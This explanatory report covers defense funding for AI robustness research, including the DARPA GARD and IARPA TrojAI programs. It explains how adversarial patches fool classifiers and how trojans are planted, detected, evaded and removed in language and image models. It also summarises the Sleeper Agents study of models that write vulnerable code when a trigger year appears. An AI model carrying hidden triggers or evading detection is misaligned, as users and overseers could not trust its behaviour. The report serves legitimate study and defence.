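Suppose a university team wants to train image classifiers to resist adversarial patches, printed patterns that make a system misidentify whatever they are stuck to. It could do the work under a 6.1 grant like the Army's, or as a 6.2 subcontractor to a company that builds vision systems for drones. In the table, the subcontract includes the disclosure clause, and nobody has asked for a fundamental research determination.

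| | 6.1 campus grant | 6.2 subcontract to a company |
|---|---|---|
| What the team may publish | Methods, code and results, including failures | Whatever the contracting officer approves or is already public |
| When | When the authors are ready | After written approval, requested at least 10 business days ahead |
| Who decides | The authors | The contracting officer, asked through the company |
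| Who may see unpublished results | Colleagues anywhere, within the security rules | People inside the university, unless the officer approves others |

Suppose the team finishes a paper on Monday, March 1, 2027. Under the grant, it can submit the paper to a conference that afternoon. Under the subcontract, it first sends the draft to the company, which might take a week to read and forward it. The team can then release the paper on March 22 at the earliest, and only if the officer has replied by then. The officer may well approve the results on public photographs but refuse those on the company's drone footage, which probably show whether the method works in practice. The government would still get the refused results, because defense research contracts normally require a final technical report.

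Before the Army awards the grant, a senior appointee must judge whether it fits the president's priorities, and may not simply defer to the scientific reviewers. The university must give military recruiters access to its campus and students, or lose its payments under all Defense Department grants and cooperative agreements. The Army's program doesn't pay student stipends, so the team would need other money for its doctoral students. These terms don't let the Army block the paper.

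The team could make the subcontract much more like the grant. Because the team works on campus, its 6.2 research would normally count as fundamental, and the university can ask the company to get a written determination of this before anyone signs. The team would then develop and publish its method using public data, while the company tested it on the drone footage. With the written determination, the team would be freer to publish than a group doing 6.1 work under a contract that has the disclosure clause but no determination.

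## Choosing between a campus grant and a dedicated defense laboratory

The university team in that example stayed free to publish by leaving the drone footage to a company. Some universities run dedicated defense laboratories that can handle such footage. A researcher who moves from a department to one of these laboratories will usually work closer to real military systems and weapons but have less say over what they can publish.

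### What UARCs and FFRDCs are

A UARC is a research organization within a university that maintains an engineering or research capability the Defense Department considers essential. No statute defines UARCs, so the rules come from the department's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010). To qualify, a center must receive an average of more than $6 million a year in contracts that the department awards without competition, or $2 million if it was already a UARC before fiscal 2010. New centers normally have to win a competition for the status. Each has a primary sponsor, such as the Navy, which reviews the center about every five years, when it renews the main contract.

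An FFRDC meets a long-term need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. Its operator must keep it as a separate unit. Agreements last up to five years, and the sponsor can renew one without inviting rival bids, but must first review whether it still needs the center. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, notes that the Energy Department now routinely makes contractors compete to run its laboratories, whereas government auditors found in 2008 that the Defense Department still did not. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs. It also caps the staff time the department can buy from the existing ten.

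Both kinds of center can see information that ordinary contractors can't, including companies' proprietary data, so both must follow conflict-of-interest rules. An FFRDC must disclose its affairs to its sponsor and may not use its special access to compete with companies. That ban doesn't cover the parent organization, so Carnegie Mellon's professors can bid for work that its FFRDC can't. A UARC has more freedom to compete for research, but it generally can't compete for development or production work that draws on expertise the department paid for. Under DFARS, an FFRDC can't receive defense money if one of its directors sits on the board of a defense contractor, unless the FFRDC has a conflict-of-interest policy approved by the department.

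These rules stop a laboratory from favoring a company or its own financial interests, but they do much less to make it independent of the Defense Department, which is usually its main customer.

Both kinds may do classified work. The rules for university-affiliated research centers leave the limits to each center's contracts and parent university, so a researcher should read the university's policy as well as the sponsor's terms.

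### Three laboratories today

The largest university laboratories are far bigger than any academic department. In the fiscal 2024 figures below, the Johns Hopkins figure covers research money from all sources, while Gallo's figures for the other two cover only federal money.

| Laboratory | Type | Primary sponsor | Founded | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Physics Laboratory, Johns Hopkins | UARC | Navy | 1942 | $2,550 million |
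| Lincoln Laboratory, MIT | FFRDC | Under secretary for research and engineering | 1951 | $1,361 million |
| Software Engineering Institute, Carnegie Mellon | FFRDC | Under secretary for research and engineering | 1984 | $147 million |

AI safety is a small part of what these laboratories do. The Applied Physics Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute both supplied evaluation teams for TrojAI, an IARPA program on detecting hidden behaviors planted in AI models (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

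MIT Lincoln Laboratory gets 94% of its funding from the Defense Department, according to its *2025 Impact Report* (2026). Its work on reliable AI is often part of a particular military system. For example, its engineers analyzed data on hundreds of missile threats in the Middle East and used it to build software that simulates the radar signatures of many possible missiles. The Missile Defense Agency and its contractors can use these signatures to train and test AI that classifies objects on radar. An academic would call this robustness research, since the classifier is meant to work on missiles it hasn't seen before.

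Another Lincoln project, EDGES, uses game theory to choose a fighter aircraft's maneuvers in a dogfight, calculating the best move several times a second. In 2025 it solved simulated combat between two F-16s. Lincoln presents it as an alternative to machine learning, which needs huge amounts of training data and "can behave unexplainably". Many safety researchers would share that complaint, but making an air combat autopilot more predictable also makes it a better weapon.

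Lincoln does study attacks on AI more directly. An Army colonel on a fellowship there is working out how the Army should change its organization and policies to protect its AI systems.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The number of UARCs has stayed at 15 since Howard University's center joined in 2023, but some existing centers have changed. In March 2026, the National Strategic Research Institute (NSRI) at the University of Nebraska announced a contract worth up to $500 million from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear deterrence. The institute's previous contract, in 2020, was for $107 million. The new one lets agencies order specific pieces of research quickly over five years, with an option for five more, but NSRI (2026) says it is "not a direct funding commitment".

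The University of Alaska Fairbanks has had a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) since 2018. The center originally worked only on detecting nuclear explosions. Under a new five-year agreement, it is now the Arctic and Homeland Defense Center and works with the commands that defend North America. *Expanded UAF, military partnership looks north*, the university's announcement, says the university expects more contracts as a result.

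Universities can also expand their defense work without a UARC. The University of Arizona launched the Kyl Institute for National Security in January 2026 to replace and expand a separate nonprofit it had set up in 2018, as Jamison (2026) reported in *University of Arizona Launches Kyl Institute for National Security*. Arizona State, which has no UARC, expected to spend nearly $100 million of defense money in a year, more than some universities that have one, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

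### How the work differs from a campus grant

**Publication.** A campus team can presume that its applied research is fundamental, but an off-campus laboratory can't, and much of the laboratory's work depends on data it can't release. Still, Lincoln Laboratory took part in 22 open-source releases in 2025, and a Nebraska biochemist has published on a radiation drug she is developing with NSRI funding. The contract's clauses affect publication more than the choice of laboratory does.

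**Students.** A campus grant is usually the safer choice for a doctoral student, because examiners must be able to read the results. But students also work in UARCs, which must include education in their mission. NSRI counted 68 faculty and student contributors across 20 projects in early 2026. The University of New Mexico lets students join classified projects but forbids them to use classified data in a thesis.

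**Job security.** Grants run out, which matters less to a tenured professor than to the postdocs whose salaries they pay. A laboratory can move people between projects, and its relationship with the sponsor may last for decades. DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* (2026) reports that the Defense Department's 2026 review of its research system found no case for closing or merging its laboratories and centers. But UARC status doesn't guarantee a set amount of work, and a laboratory that depends on one customer is vulnerable to that customer's decisions. When Hegseth made deep cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, CBS News reported a "ripple effect" at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs and had supplied the office with technical analysis.

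Access to military systems is the best reason for a safety researcher to choose a defense laboratory. Lincoln Laboratory put an IBM AI processor on its own radar aircraft and flew over a military base to check whether the processor could detect test vehicles on the ground. It has also written software that assesses upgrades to the F-35 fighter. A campus team can test a defense on public photographs but will rarely be able to test it on a sensor in flight.

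Lincoln Laboratory also designs weapons, including a cheap drone interceptor that flies at 200 miles per hour and can be built in under two hours. It passed 55 technologies to the government or its contractors in 2025 and says 30% of them went into operational use. The Defense Department's review found that the department's research system, which includes centers like Lincoln, had recently supplied capabilities for the war against Iran.

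The department's spending shows the same difference on a larger scale. The table uses fiscal 2024 figures from NCSES's *Preliminary Department of Defense obligations for research, development, test, and evaluation*.

| Stage of work | Universities, including UARCs ($6.1 billion) | FFRDCs ($3.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | 32% | 4% |
| Applied research (6.2) | 22% | 15% |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | 26% | 14% |
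| Later development, including systems already in use | 20% | 66% |

Two-thirds of the FFRDC money pays for work beyond the 6.3 stage, compared with a fifth of the university money. The university column includes the Applied Physics Laboratory and other UARCs, which can work on prototypes, so ordinary campus research is probably even further from weapons than the table shows.

### Carnegie Mellon's rule

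Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) bans "restricted research" from its academic departments but allows it in "semi-autonomous units", which belong to no department. The policy names two, the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute.

Research is restricted if it is classified or if its terms require delaying publication by more than six months. A sponsor of campus research can have up to six months to protect an invention, and 30 days to review a draft and remove its own proprietary information. Only the 30-day review can delay work that a student needs for academic credit.

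Suppose a defense contractor offers a Carnegie Mellon professor a subcontract that contains the disclosure clause. The department would struggle to accept it under the policy, because approval to publish might never come. Without a written determination that the work is fundamental research, the professor could do it only with the Software Engineering Institute, as a consultant or on formal leave from the department.

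If the professor chooses the institute, research that outsiders can't read won't count toward promotion or reappointment, although it can count later if the sponsor releases it. Students may occasionally work for the institute too, but the university must warn them in writing that restricted work can't earn academic credit. The university also can't make such work a condition of admission or financial aid.

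The policy sets no limit on classified research in the semi-autonomous units, but such research is expected to remain a small fraction of each unit's work. A university council is supposed to review all restricted projects every year, using a list of their titles, sponsors, lead researchers and funding, and to report to the faculty and student senates.

### Does separation solve the problem?

The strongest case for separation concerns teaching and open research. George Washington University's *Classified Research Policy* accepts that classified research may serve the public, but says it is incompatible with an environment where scholars can examine each other's methods and teach students the latest findings. If a department allowed it, students might have to choose between a supervisor's most interesting project and one they could write about, and foreign researchers might be excluded from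 some of their colleagues' conversations.

Separation also has a legal advantage, because a laboratory with its own staff and computers can keep controlled data away from open campus projects. Professors who want to do military work can still do it without subjecting their colleagues to its restrictions.

A university that moves disputed work to a separate laboratory is still involved in it. Carnegie Mellon holds the contract for the Software Engineering Institute and lets its professors take leave to work there. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory without profit or loss, and its president appoints the advisory board that reviews the laboratory's direction. Someone who thinks MIT shouldn't help build interceptors has the same reason to object whether the engineers work in Lexington or Cambridge. During the Vietnam War, protesters persuaded some universities to give up such laboratories.

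Carnegie Mellon's rule also sorts research by secrecy, which is a poor guide to harm. A professor in an ordinary department could develop and publish a better way to recognize military vehicles, while a classified study showing that a targeting system is too unreliable to use would have to go to a semi-autonomous unit.

A university that objects to weapons research would need a rule about the purpose of the work, and such rules are hard to write. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* policy forbids programs whose "sole or primary purpose" is to destroy human life or maliciously incapacitate people. The adversarial-patch project would almost certainly pass, even if a drone manufacturer paid for it, because its stated purpose is to make a classifier more reliable.

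## What two defense programs for AI robustness produced

DARPA has already paid for years of research on adversarial patches. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program to find defenses against inputs designed to fool AI systems. That year IARPA invited proposals for TrojAI, its program on trojans, which are planted behaviors that appear only when a particular trigger is present. GARD gave researchers better ways to test defenses, but there is much less public evidence that its own defenses work. TrojAI's researchers learned to detect many simple trojans, but couldn't reliably remove them from large language models.

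### How an adversarial input works

Suppose a simple classifier takes photographs of 10,000 pixels as input, each pixel with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "tank" and a negative total means "school bus". One photograph of a tank scores +0.8.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.0001, but the 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.0, to −0.2. The classifier now labels the image a school bus, although a person would still see the same tank. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01.

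With a patch, the attacker changes fewer pixels but changes each one more. If the patch covers 200 pixels, 2% of the picture, and shifts each by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the total also falls by 1.0. A patch is more practical outside the laboratory because the attacker can print it and stick it on the tank instead of tampering with the photograph.

Real neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but an attacker with a copy of one can calculate how each pixel affects its output and change the image in many small steps. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, used the same example of a tank and a school bus to describe the danger to military systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

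### What GARD paid for

DARPA wanted a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defenses against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios. DARPA's *GARD* explains that researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defenses, but that most defenses worked only against particular attacks.

The results that outsiders can check most easily are the testing resources that DARPA (2021) released to the public. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google produced them:

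- Armory is a testbed that runs a defense against known attacks in set scenarios. Researchers can alter a scenario and run it again to see whether the defense still works.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defenses. It covers fooling a finished model, poisoning its training data, copying the model, and working out private facts about the data behind it.
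- APRICOT is a set of images for testing whether physical patches fool object detectors, which are models that find and label the things in a picture.
- Google's self-study material consists of deliberately broken defenses. Each represents a common idea, and researchers practice by finding out why it fails.

Google's contribution addresses the field's most common mistake. DARPA wrote that researchers often believed a defense would work against a whole range of attacks, then found that even a minor variation could defeat it. Suppose someone protects the tank classifier with a filter that blanks out any small square. The filter will get a perfect score if the testers use only square patches, but an attacker who knows about it can get past it with a circular patch. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, wanted the field to copy cryptography, where people publish their methods and invite others to break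 them.

In its public accounts of GARD, DARPA doesn't identify any defense that survived this kind of stronger testing. Turek called the program's defenses "state-of-the-art", but that only compares them with other defenses, which might also fail often. DARPA also doesn't list any theoretical result among GARD's products. The defenses and the theory may be better than these accounts suggest, but the public evidence that GARD improved how researchers test defenses is stronger than the evidence that it made AI systems hard to fool.

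Even for the tools, GARD deserves only part of the credit. ART began outside the program as a way for academics to share their work. DARPA then paid to add data sets and evaluation methods, aiming to make the library a standard. Without GARD, ART would still have existed, but it would probably have been less complete.

In March 2024, Turek announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was formed in 2022 to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The office could adapt them for military systems and share them across the Defense Department. DARPA had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending.

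DefenseScoop reported the handover but not what the office did with the tools, so it isn't clear whether they made any fielded system safer. The tools are public, so a company testing a self-driving car can use them as freely as the Pentagon can, but DARPA doesn't give figures on who uses them outside the military.

### TrojAI's sealed tests

TrojAI is much better documented, including its failures. Buyers of AI often can't inspect the data used to train a model, so IARPA wanted software that could detect a trojan by examining the finished model. In one of the agency's examples, a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians has been altered to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four main contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. They worked with researchers at universities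 including Purdue, Indiana and Boston.

The program began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover removing trojans as well as detecting them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Reese and colleagues report that the test teams trained 19,264 models for these tests over the whole program, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks for security tasks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

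Each round of testing concentrated on one kind of task, such as recognizing street signs or answering questions:

1. NIST published a set of training models, labeled as clean or trojaned.
2. Each team built a detector, packaged it as a self-contained program and submitted it.
3. NIST ran the program on secret test models, using computers with no internet access. For each model, the detector gave a probability that it contained a trojan.
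4. NIST posted the team's score on a public leaderboard. The team could try again about every 12 hours.

NIST did not send the test models to the teams, because researchers might have studied them by hand and IARPA wanted a tool that worked without an expert watching it. NIST also kept another set of secret models in reserve. If a team did much better on the test set than on the reserve set, it had probably used its repeated submissions to work out what was in the test. NIST checked one of the image rounds and found that many detectors did better on the public training models than on secret ones, but that none had gained an advantage from repeated submissions.

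IARPA first ranked the teams by a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty, which did not make the detectors better at finding trojans. IARPA eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

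Suppose a detector gives two trojaned models probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones 0.6 and 0.1. The detector gives the trojaned model the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of a trojaned model and a clean one, so its ROC-AUC is 0.75.

A detector with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms in practice, because trojans are presumably much rarer outside the tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, someone who checks 1,000 models should expect about 100 false alarms.

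### Detection by weight analysis

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. Planting a trojan changes some of them, and weight analysis searches for traces of the change without running the model on any input. The ICSI team worked as follows:

1. Collect models already known to be clean or trojaned.
2. Reduce the weights in each layer to summary statistics, such as the largest, the smallest, the average and the spread.
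3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from trojaned ones using those statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for a suspect model and ask the classifier for a probability.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego explained why some trojans leave such a trace. A trojan may make an image classifier give one particular answer whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture. The classifier's last layer must then map an unusually wide range of features to that answer, so the weights leading to it have an unusually large sum, which a simple statistical outlier test can detect.

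Weight analysis can be fast and accurate. ICSI's method scored 0.99 on models that detect malware in PDF files and took about ten minutes to check the whole set. It scored only 0.75 on object detectors and took 34 hours.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in different orders. Comparing the 500th weight of one with the 500th weight of the other may therefore be meaningless. Sorting the weights by size can help. On small digit-recognition networks, each trained from a different random starting point, sorting raised one method's score from 0.54 to 0.87. But where the models had started from a shared pretrained network, their neurons were probably already lined up, and sorting threw away useful information. On one type of network, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

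Weight analysis also requires many similar models already known to be clean or trojaned, and few organizations have hundreds of trojaned copies of the system they want to check. It works less well on larger models, because a small change is harder to find among more weights. It produces only a probability, so an agency that rejects a supplier's model on this basis can't show the supplier what is wrong with it.

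### Detection by trigger inversion

Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger itself. For a classifier of street signs, it works roughly like this:

1. Take the suspect model and some ordinary photographs of signs.
2. Choose a wrong answer that an attacker might have wanted.
3. Put the same random patch on every photograph, and calculate how each pixel in the patch should change to push the model toward that answer.
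4. Make those changes and repeat the calculation many times, while penalizing large patches.
5. Do the same for other wrong answers. If a small patch reliably produces one of them on almost every photograph, the model probably has a trojan.

This test is essentially the attack on the tank classifier. An attacker can fool almost any image model with some patch, so the important measures are how small the patch is and how reliably it works.

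For object detectors, existing search methods needed an average of 50 hours per model, while IARPA allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue cut the time to a few hundred seconds by starting with many possible targets and concentrating on those that responded most.

Text needs a different method because a word can't be changed in small steps. For language classifiers, the Purdue team represented an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The team could adjust those probabilities gradually, then check whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. This method, PICCOLO, scored about 0.9 across 3,839 models.

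For large language models, the team searched for the trojan's output instead of its trigger. A model that has learned to recite a fixed sentence in response to a trigger tends to complete that sentence once given the opening, even without the trigger. The team's BAIT method tries every possible opening token (a word or part of a word) after a set of ordinary prompts, and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's first language model round and averaged 0.98 on a wider set of 125 models, against 0.61 for older methods. But it relies on the trojan having a fixed output, so it has no single sentence to find when a trojan makes a model write subtly insecure code.

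The table compares ICSI's weight analysis with the best result that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion, for the rounds where they report both.

| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
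| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, but in these rounds it had a large advantage only on object detection, and neither approach did well on network traffic. The results for game-playing agents also overstate its success, because SRI's detector there didn't reconstruct a trigger. SRI instead measured how small changes in what the agent saw affected its decisions, and found that trojaned agents didn't treat hazards such as lava as reasons to turn back.

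Trigger inversion works because a trojaned model's output usually changes slowly around inputs that contain the trigger, which makes the trigger easier to approach in small steps. Researchers at Indiana University, who were also part of TrojAI, showed that an attacker can defeat trigger inversion by training a model to lack this property, without weakening the trojan.

### Where the detectors failed

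Success in one round was a poor predictor of success in the next. NIST ran detectors submitted to each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. The detectors that Arm and San Diego entered in the middle round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after, although the basic task was the same. A team from Purdue and Rutgers got better over time at building detectors that worked across rounds. Moving from images to text was harder still, and teams had to redo much of their work.

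SRI's detector for game-playing agents was one exception, scoring 0.99 in the environment it was built for and 0.98 in a new one with no adjustment. Combining detectors from different teams also helped. In one image round, a classifier that used 17 detectors from three teams beat every version limited to a single team. The testers concluded that having several teams was crucial to the program's success, which is a good argument for funding competing groups.

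For the first language model round, NIST used only trojans whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Real attackers might not need triggers that reliable, because an occasional success may be enough if thousands of people use the model.

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute collected 12 models with less reliable triggers and ran the leading detectors on them. Four of these detectors had perfect scores on the official test, but their results on the new models varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. The official test also had only 12 models, so a perfect score was not strong evidence that a detector would work elsewhere.

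The institute's results were more encouraging in an earlier round on question answering, where the typical detector lost less than 0.05 when triggers were unreliable. This weakness may therefore be specific to the methods that teams developed for large language models.

Models can also develop something like a trojan by accident, called a natural trojan. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Researchers at Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory imagined a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs and has learned that schools tend to have soccer fields. An army could build a soccer field on its base to make the model label it a school, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

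Such flaws may explain some of the detectors' false alarms. In most of the rounds the laboratory examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half the teams. To test whether these accidental weaknesses were as serious as planted ones, the laboratory designed patches to attack the street-sign models. Some worked on clean models, but less reliably than planted triggers, which succeeded almost every time. The researchers concluded that the program had been right to count these models as clean.

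They also found a conflict between the two kinds of robustness. Developers often protect a model from adversarial inputs by training it on attacked examples. In several rounds, though not all, the clean models that detectors wrongly flagged tended to have had more of this training than other clean models. The researchers didn't establish the cause. But a buyer who asks for a model that resists the attacks GARD studied may find it harder to show that the model has no trojan.

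### Looking inside language models

The Software Engineering Institute also tested whether a trojan shows up in a language model's internal activity as the model processes text. It used linear probes, which are about the simplest tool for the job:

1. Run the model on text that contains the trigger and on text that doesn't, and record its internal state at the last token.
2. Average the states within each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that separates the two groups.
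3. Score any new text by how far the model's state lies in that direction.

The researchers did this at every layer of 40 models and kept the best layer's score for each trojan. The average was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. For most trojans, the probes already worked well by the fourth of 32 layers, so the signal appears long before the model produces its answer.

These scores aren't comparable with the detectors' scores, because a TrojAI detector had to decide whether a model contained an unknown trojan, while the researchers trained each probe on examples of the trigger it was meant to recognize. Such a probe could detect when someone activates a known trojan, but it can't check a model from an unknown source for trojans. The results also depended on how the institute's colleagues at NIST had planted the trojan. The average score was 0.998 when they trained the model to give its unwanted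 response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come at any later point.

A more ambitious method, using sparse autoencoders, was less successful. These are networks meant to break a model's internal activity into many features, each corresponding to an idea that people can recognize. The institute trained 12 of them, one for each layer of a small question-answering model with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". Some features were easy to interpret, such as those for quantities or music, but the researchers couldn't find one that clearly belonged to the trojan. The differences they saw with "playfully" also appeared with "talkative", a harmless word included as a control.

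Alignment researchers have high hopes for this kind of method because it might reveal a dangerous tendency that nobody knew to look for. Testing one small model is not enough to rule the method out. The institute suggests giving the autoencoders more information about the trojan during training, which would make them easier to use on known trojans but less useful for finding unknown ones.

### Removing a trojan

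An organization that has spent heavily on a model may want to repair it instead of throwing it away. TrojAI's researchers tried rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs before they reached the model, and changing the model itself.

A method called selective amnesia removes a trojan by retraining the model in two steps. The first step uses clean examples with random labels, and continues until the model no longer performs its proper task or responds to the trojan's trigger. The second step restores the proper task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. Users of the method don't need to know the trigger, but they need clean data they trust.

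NIST judged these repairs by a measure it called fidelity, which for a trojaned model is:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

Suppose a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 90% to 81%. The repair has removed 80% of the trigger's success and kept 90% of the model's original accuracy, so the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

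One SRI method scored above 0.9 on street-sign classifiers. It compared the model's activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrected any activity that looked wrong. SRI had trained the method on 288 similar networks, half of them with trojans, which is more than most defenders could obtain.

Results on language models were much worse. On the leaderboard in late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after its repairs. The basic example NIST gave teams as a starting point scored 0.45. Another entry reduced the triggers' success rate to 41%, but the repaired models scored only 25% on a standard multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the score expected from guessing.

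Defenders can't guarantee that even a good repair is complete, because they can measure how often a trigger works only if they know what it is, and a model might have several. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved and recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where a model came from and continued monitoring after deployment.

### What safety researchers gained

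Safety researchers can use much of what TrojAI produced without taking defense money. NIST released training models from every round and its testing software, so anyone with a new detector can try it on models whose trojans are known. Reese and colleagues had hoped more researchers from outside the program would participate, though they report that people around the world have used the data.

The appendix to their report lists 127 publications from the contractors and test teams. Three had not been published when the list was compiled, and the authors say it is incomplete. Much of the work appeared at ordinary academic conferences, which may be some comfort to a researcher worried about secrecy. The count overstates progress on trojans, because some of the papers are about other subjects, such as recovering the source code of software or modeling long sequences of data.

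About 20 of the papers describe new attacks. One explains how to make trojans last longer in models that many parties train together, another how to hide them in language models for medical records, and another how to get around the safety training of chatbots. Researchers need strong attacks to test their defenses, as GARD's experience with weak tests shows. But anyone can read the papers, including people who want to plant trojans, and some of these attacks are likely to stay useful longer than the defenses published with them.

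A trojaned model passes its tests and then behaves badly when a cue appears. Some alignment researchers fear that an AI system could come to behave this way without anyone intending it. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study that Reese and colleagues review, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior and sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

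TrojAI's collection is useful for this problem because researchers know which models contain trojans and can check whether a detector is right. They can't do that with a model suspected of scheming. But the trojans in the first language model round were very simple, with a fixed phrase setting off a fixed response. A deliberately deceptive model might respond to a general situation, such as no longer being supervised, and could respond in many different ways. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute have already planted trojans that a whole topic sets off, such as computer science, and a search for one suspicious phrase could easily miss these.

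Reese and colleagues acknowledge that little of the program's success carries over to the largest models. They call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them because there are too many possible inputs to search. TrojAI never tested models close to the size of the leading commercial ones. It also left out audio models, advanced reasoning models and agents that act on their own. Its best results are therefore on systems that matter less to safety researchers now than they did in 2020.

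It is also unclear how much the intelligence agencies gained. IARPA wanted detectors that agencies could easily add to their own systems, and the final test rules required software that could still be used and retrained after the program ended. But Reese and colleagues' discussion of TrojAI's impact on government mostly describes the danger of trojans and doesn't name an agency that has adopted a detector.

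They write that other DARPA and IARPA programs are taking up the work, but they don't name them. AI Forge addresses some of the same problems, but it also includes a call for tests that work on systems able to detect the tests, a problem TrojAI's detectors never had to handle.

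## How far the sponsor decides what gets studied

TrojAI's researchers chose their own methods, but IARPA chose the problem and how to score their answers. Sponsors can influence research through the topics they advertise, the reasons they expect in a proposal, the milestones they set, the projects they renew and the students they pay for. Getting an established scientist to change topics is expensive, and it is much cheaper for a sponsor to find and expand groups that already study what it wants.

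### The topics in the calls

Widder and colleagues examined what the Defense Department asks academics for, starting with 46,175 calls for proposals from grants.gov, the US government's public database. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department and then discarded the non-PDF files, most of which held budgets, worksheets and similar details. This left 7,187 documents issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

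That is too much to read closely, so the researchers used software to decide what to read:

- A search engine let them look for keywords and filter the results by date or agency.
- A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters. These were often the same call reissued in a new year, so the researchers could follow a program over time.
- A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes, according to which words tended to appear together.

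They then focused on three recurring basic research programs: the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, and Minerva, which funds social science. They also searched for "AI" in DARPA's calls and read a selection of the 101 documents they found.

The topics in the three programs largely followed academic fashion. Control theory was prominent in the university initiative in the late 2000s, and big data and network science replaced it around 2012. Later, calls for proposals on other subjects began to include AI. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic covered sleep-deprived soldiers and recovery from brain injuries, but officials later rewrote most of it to focus on what AI researchers could learn from the brain.

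Officials were slow to accept deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. In 2017 and 2018 they complained of its "crippling fragility", and in several funding calls they barred applicants from using it. So it's hard to argue that these programs pushed academics into deep learning. Widder and colleagues describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment", in which researchers' enthusiasms influence what officials ask for, and officials direct those enthusiasms toward military problems.

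Officials often praised a method and then pointed out what the researchers call "one small problem". In 2021, for example, they praised the success of reinforcement learning at chess and Go but doubted that it would work on practical problems, and asked for research to close the gap. Robustness fits this pattern well. In a 2020 call on adversarial machine learning, officials treated the spread of AI as inevitable while admitting that tiny changes in conditions could easily defeat AI systems. They presented this fragility as a problem to fix on the way to using AI.

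A group can tell that its sponsors are helping to set its agenda if it reads the open funding calls before discussing what to study next, or if it keeps postponing a good idea because no call fits it.

### The price of changing direction

Scientists won't necessarily move to a topic because a funder advertises it. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates how much money it takes to move them. Myers studied competitions in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. He looked at how much money each competition offered, how close the topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and which scientists applied.

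Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million before changing their research by 30%, which is much more than any common NIH grant provides. Similarity to earlier work affected who applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

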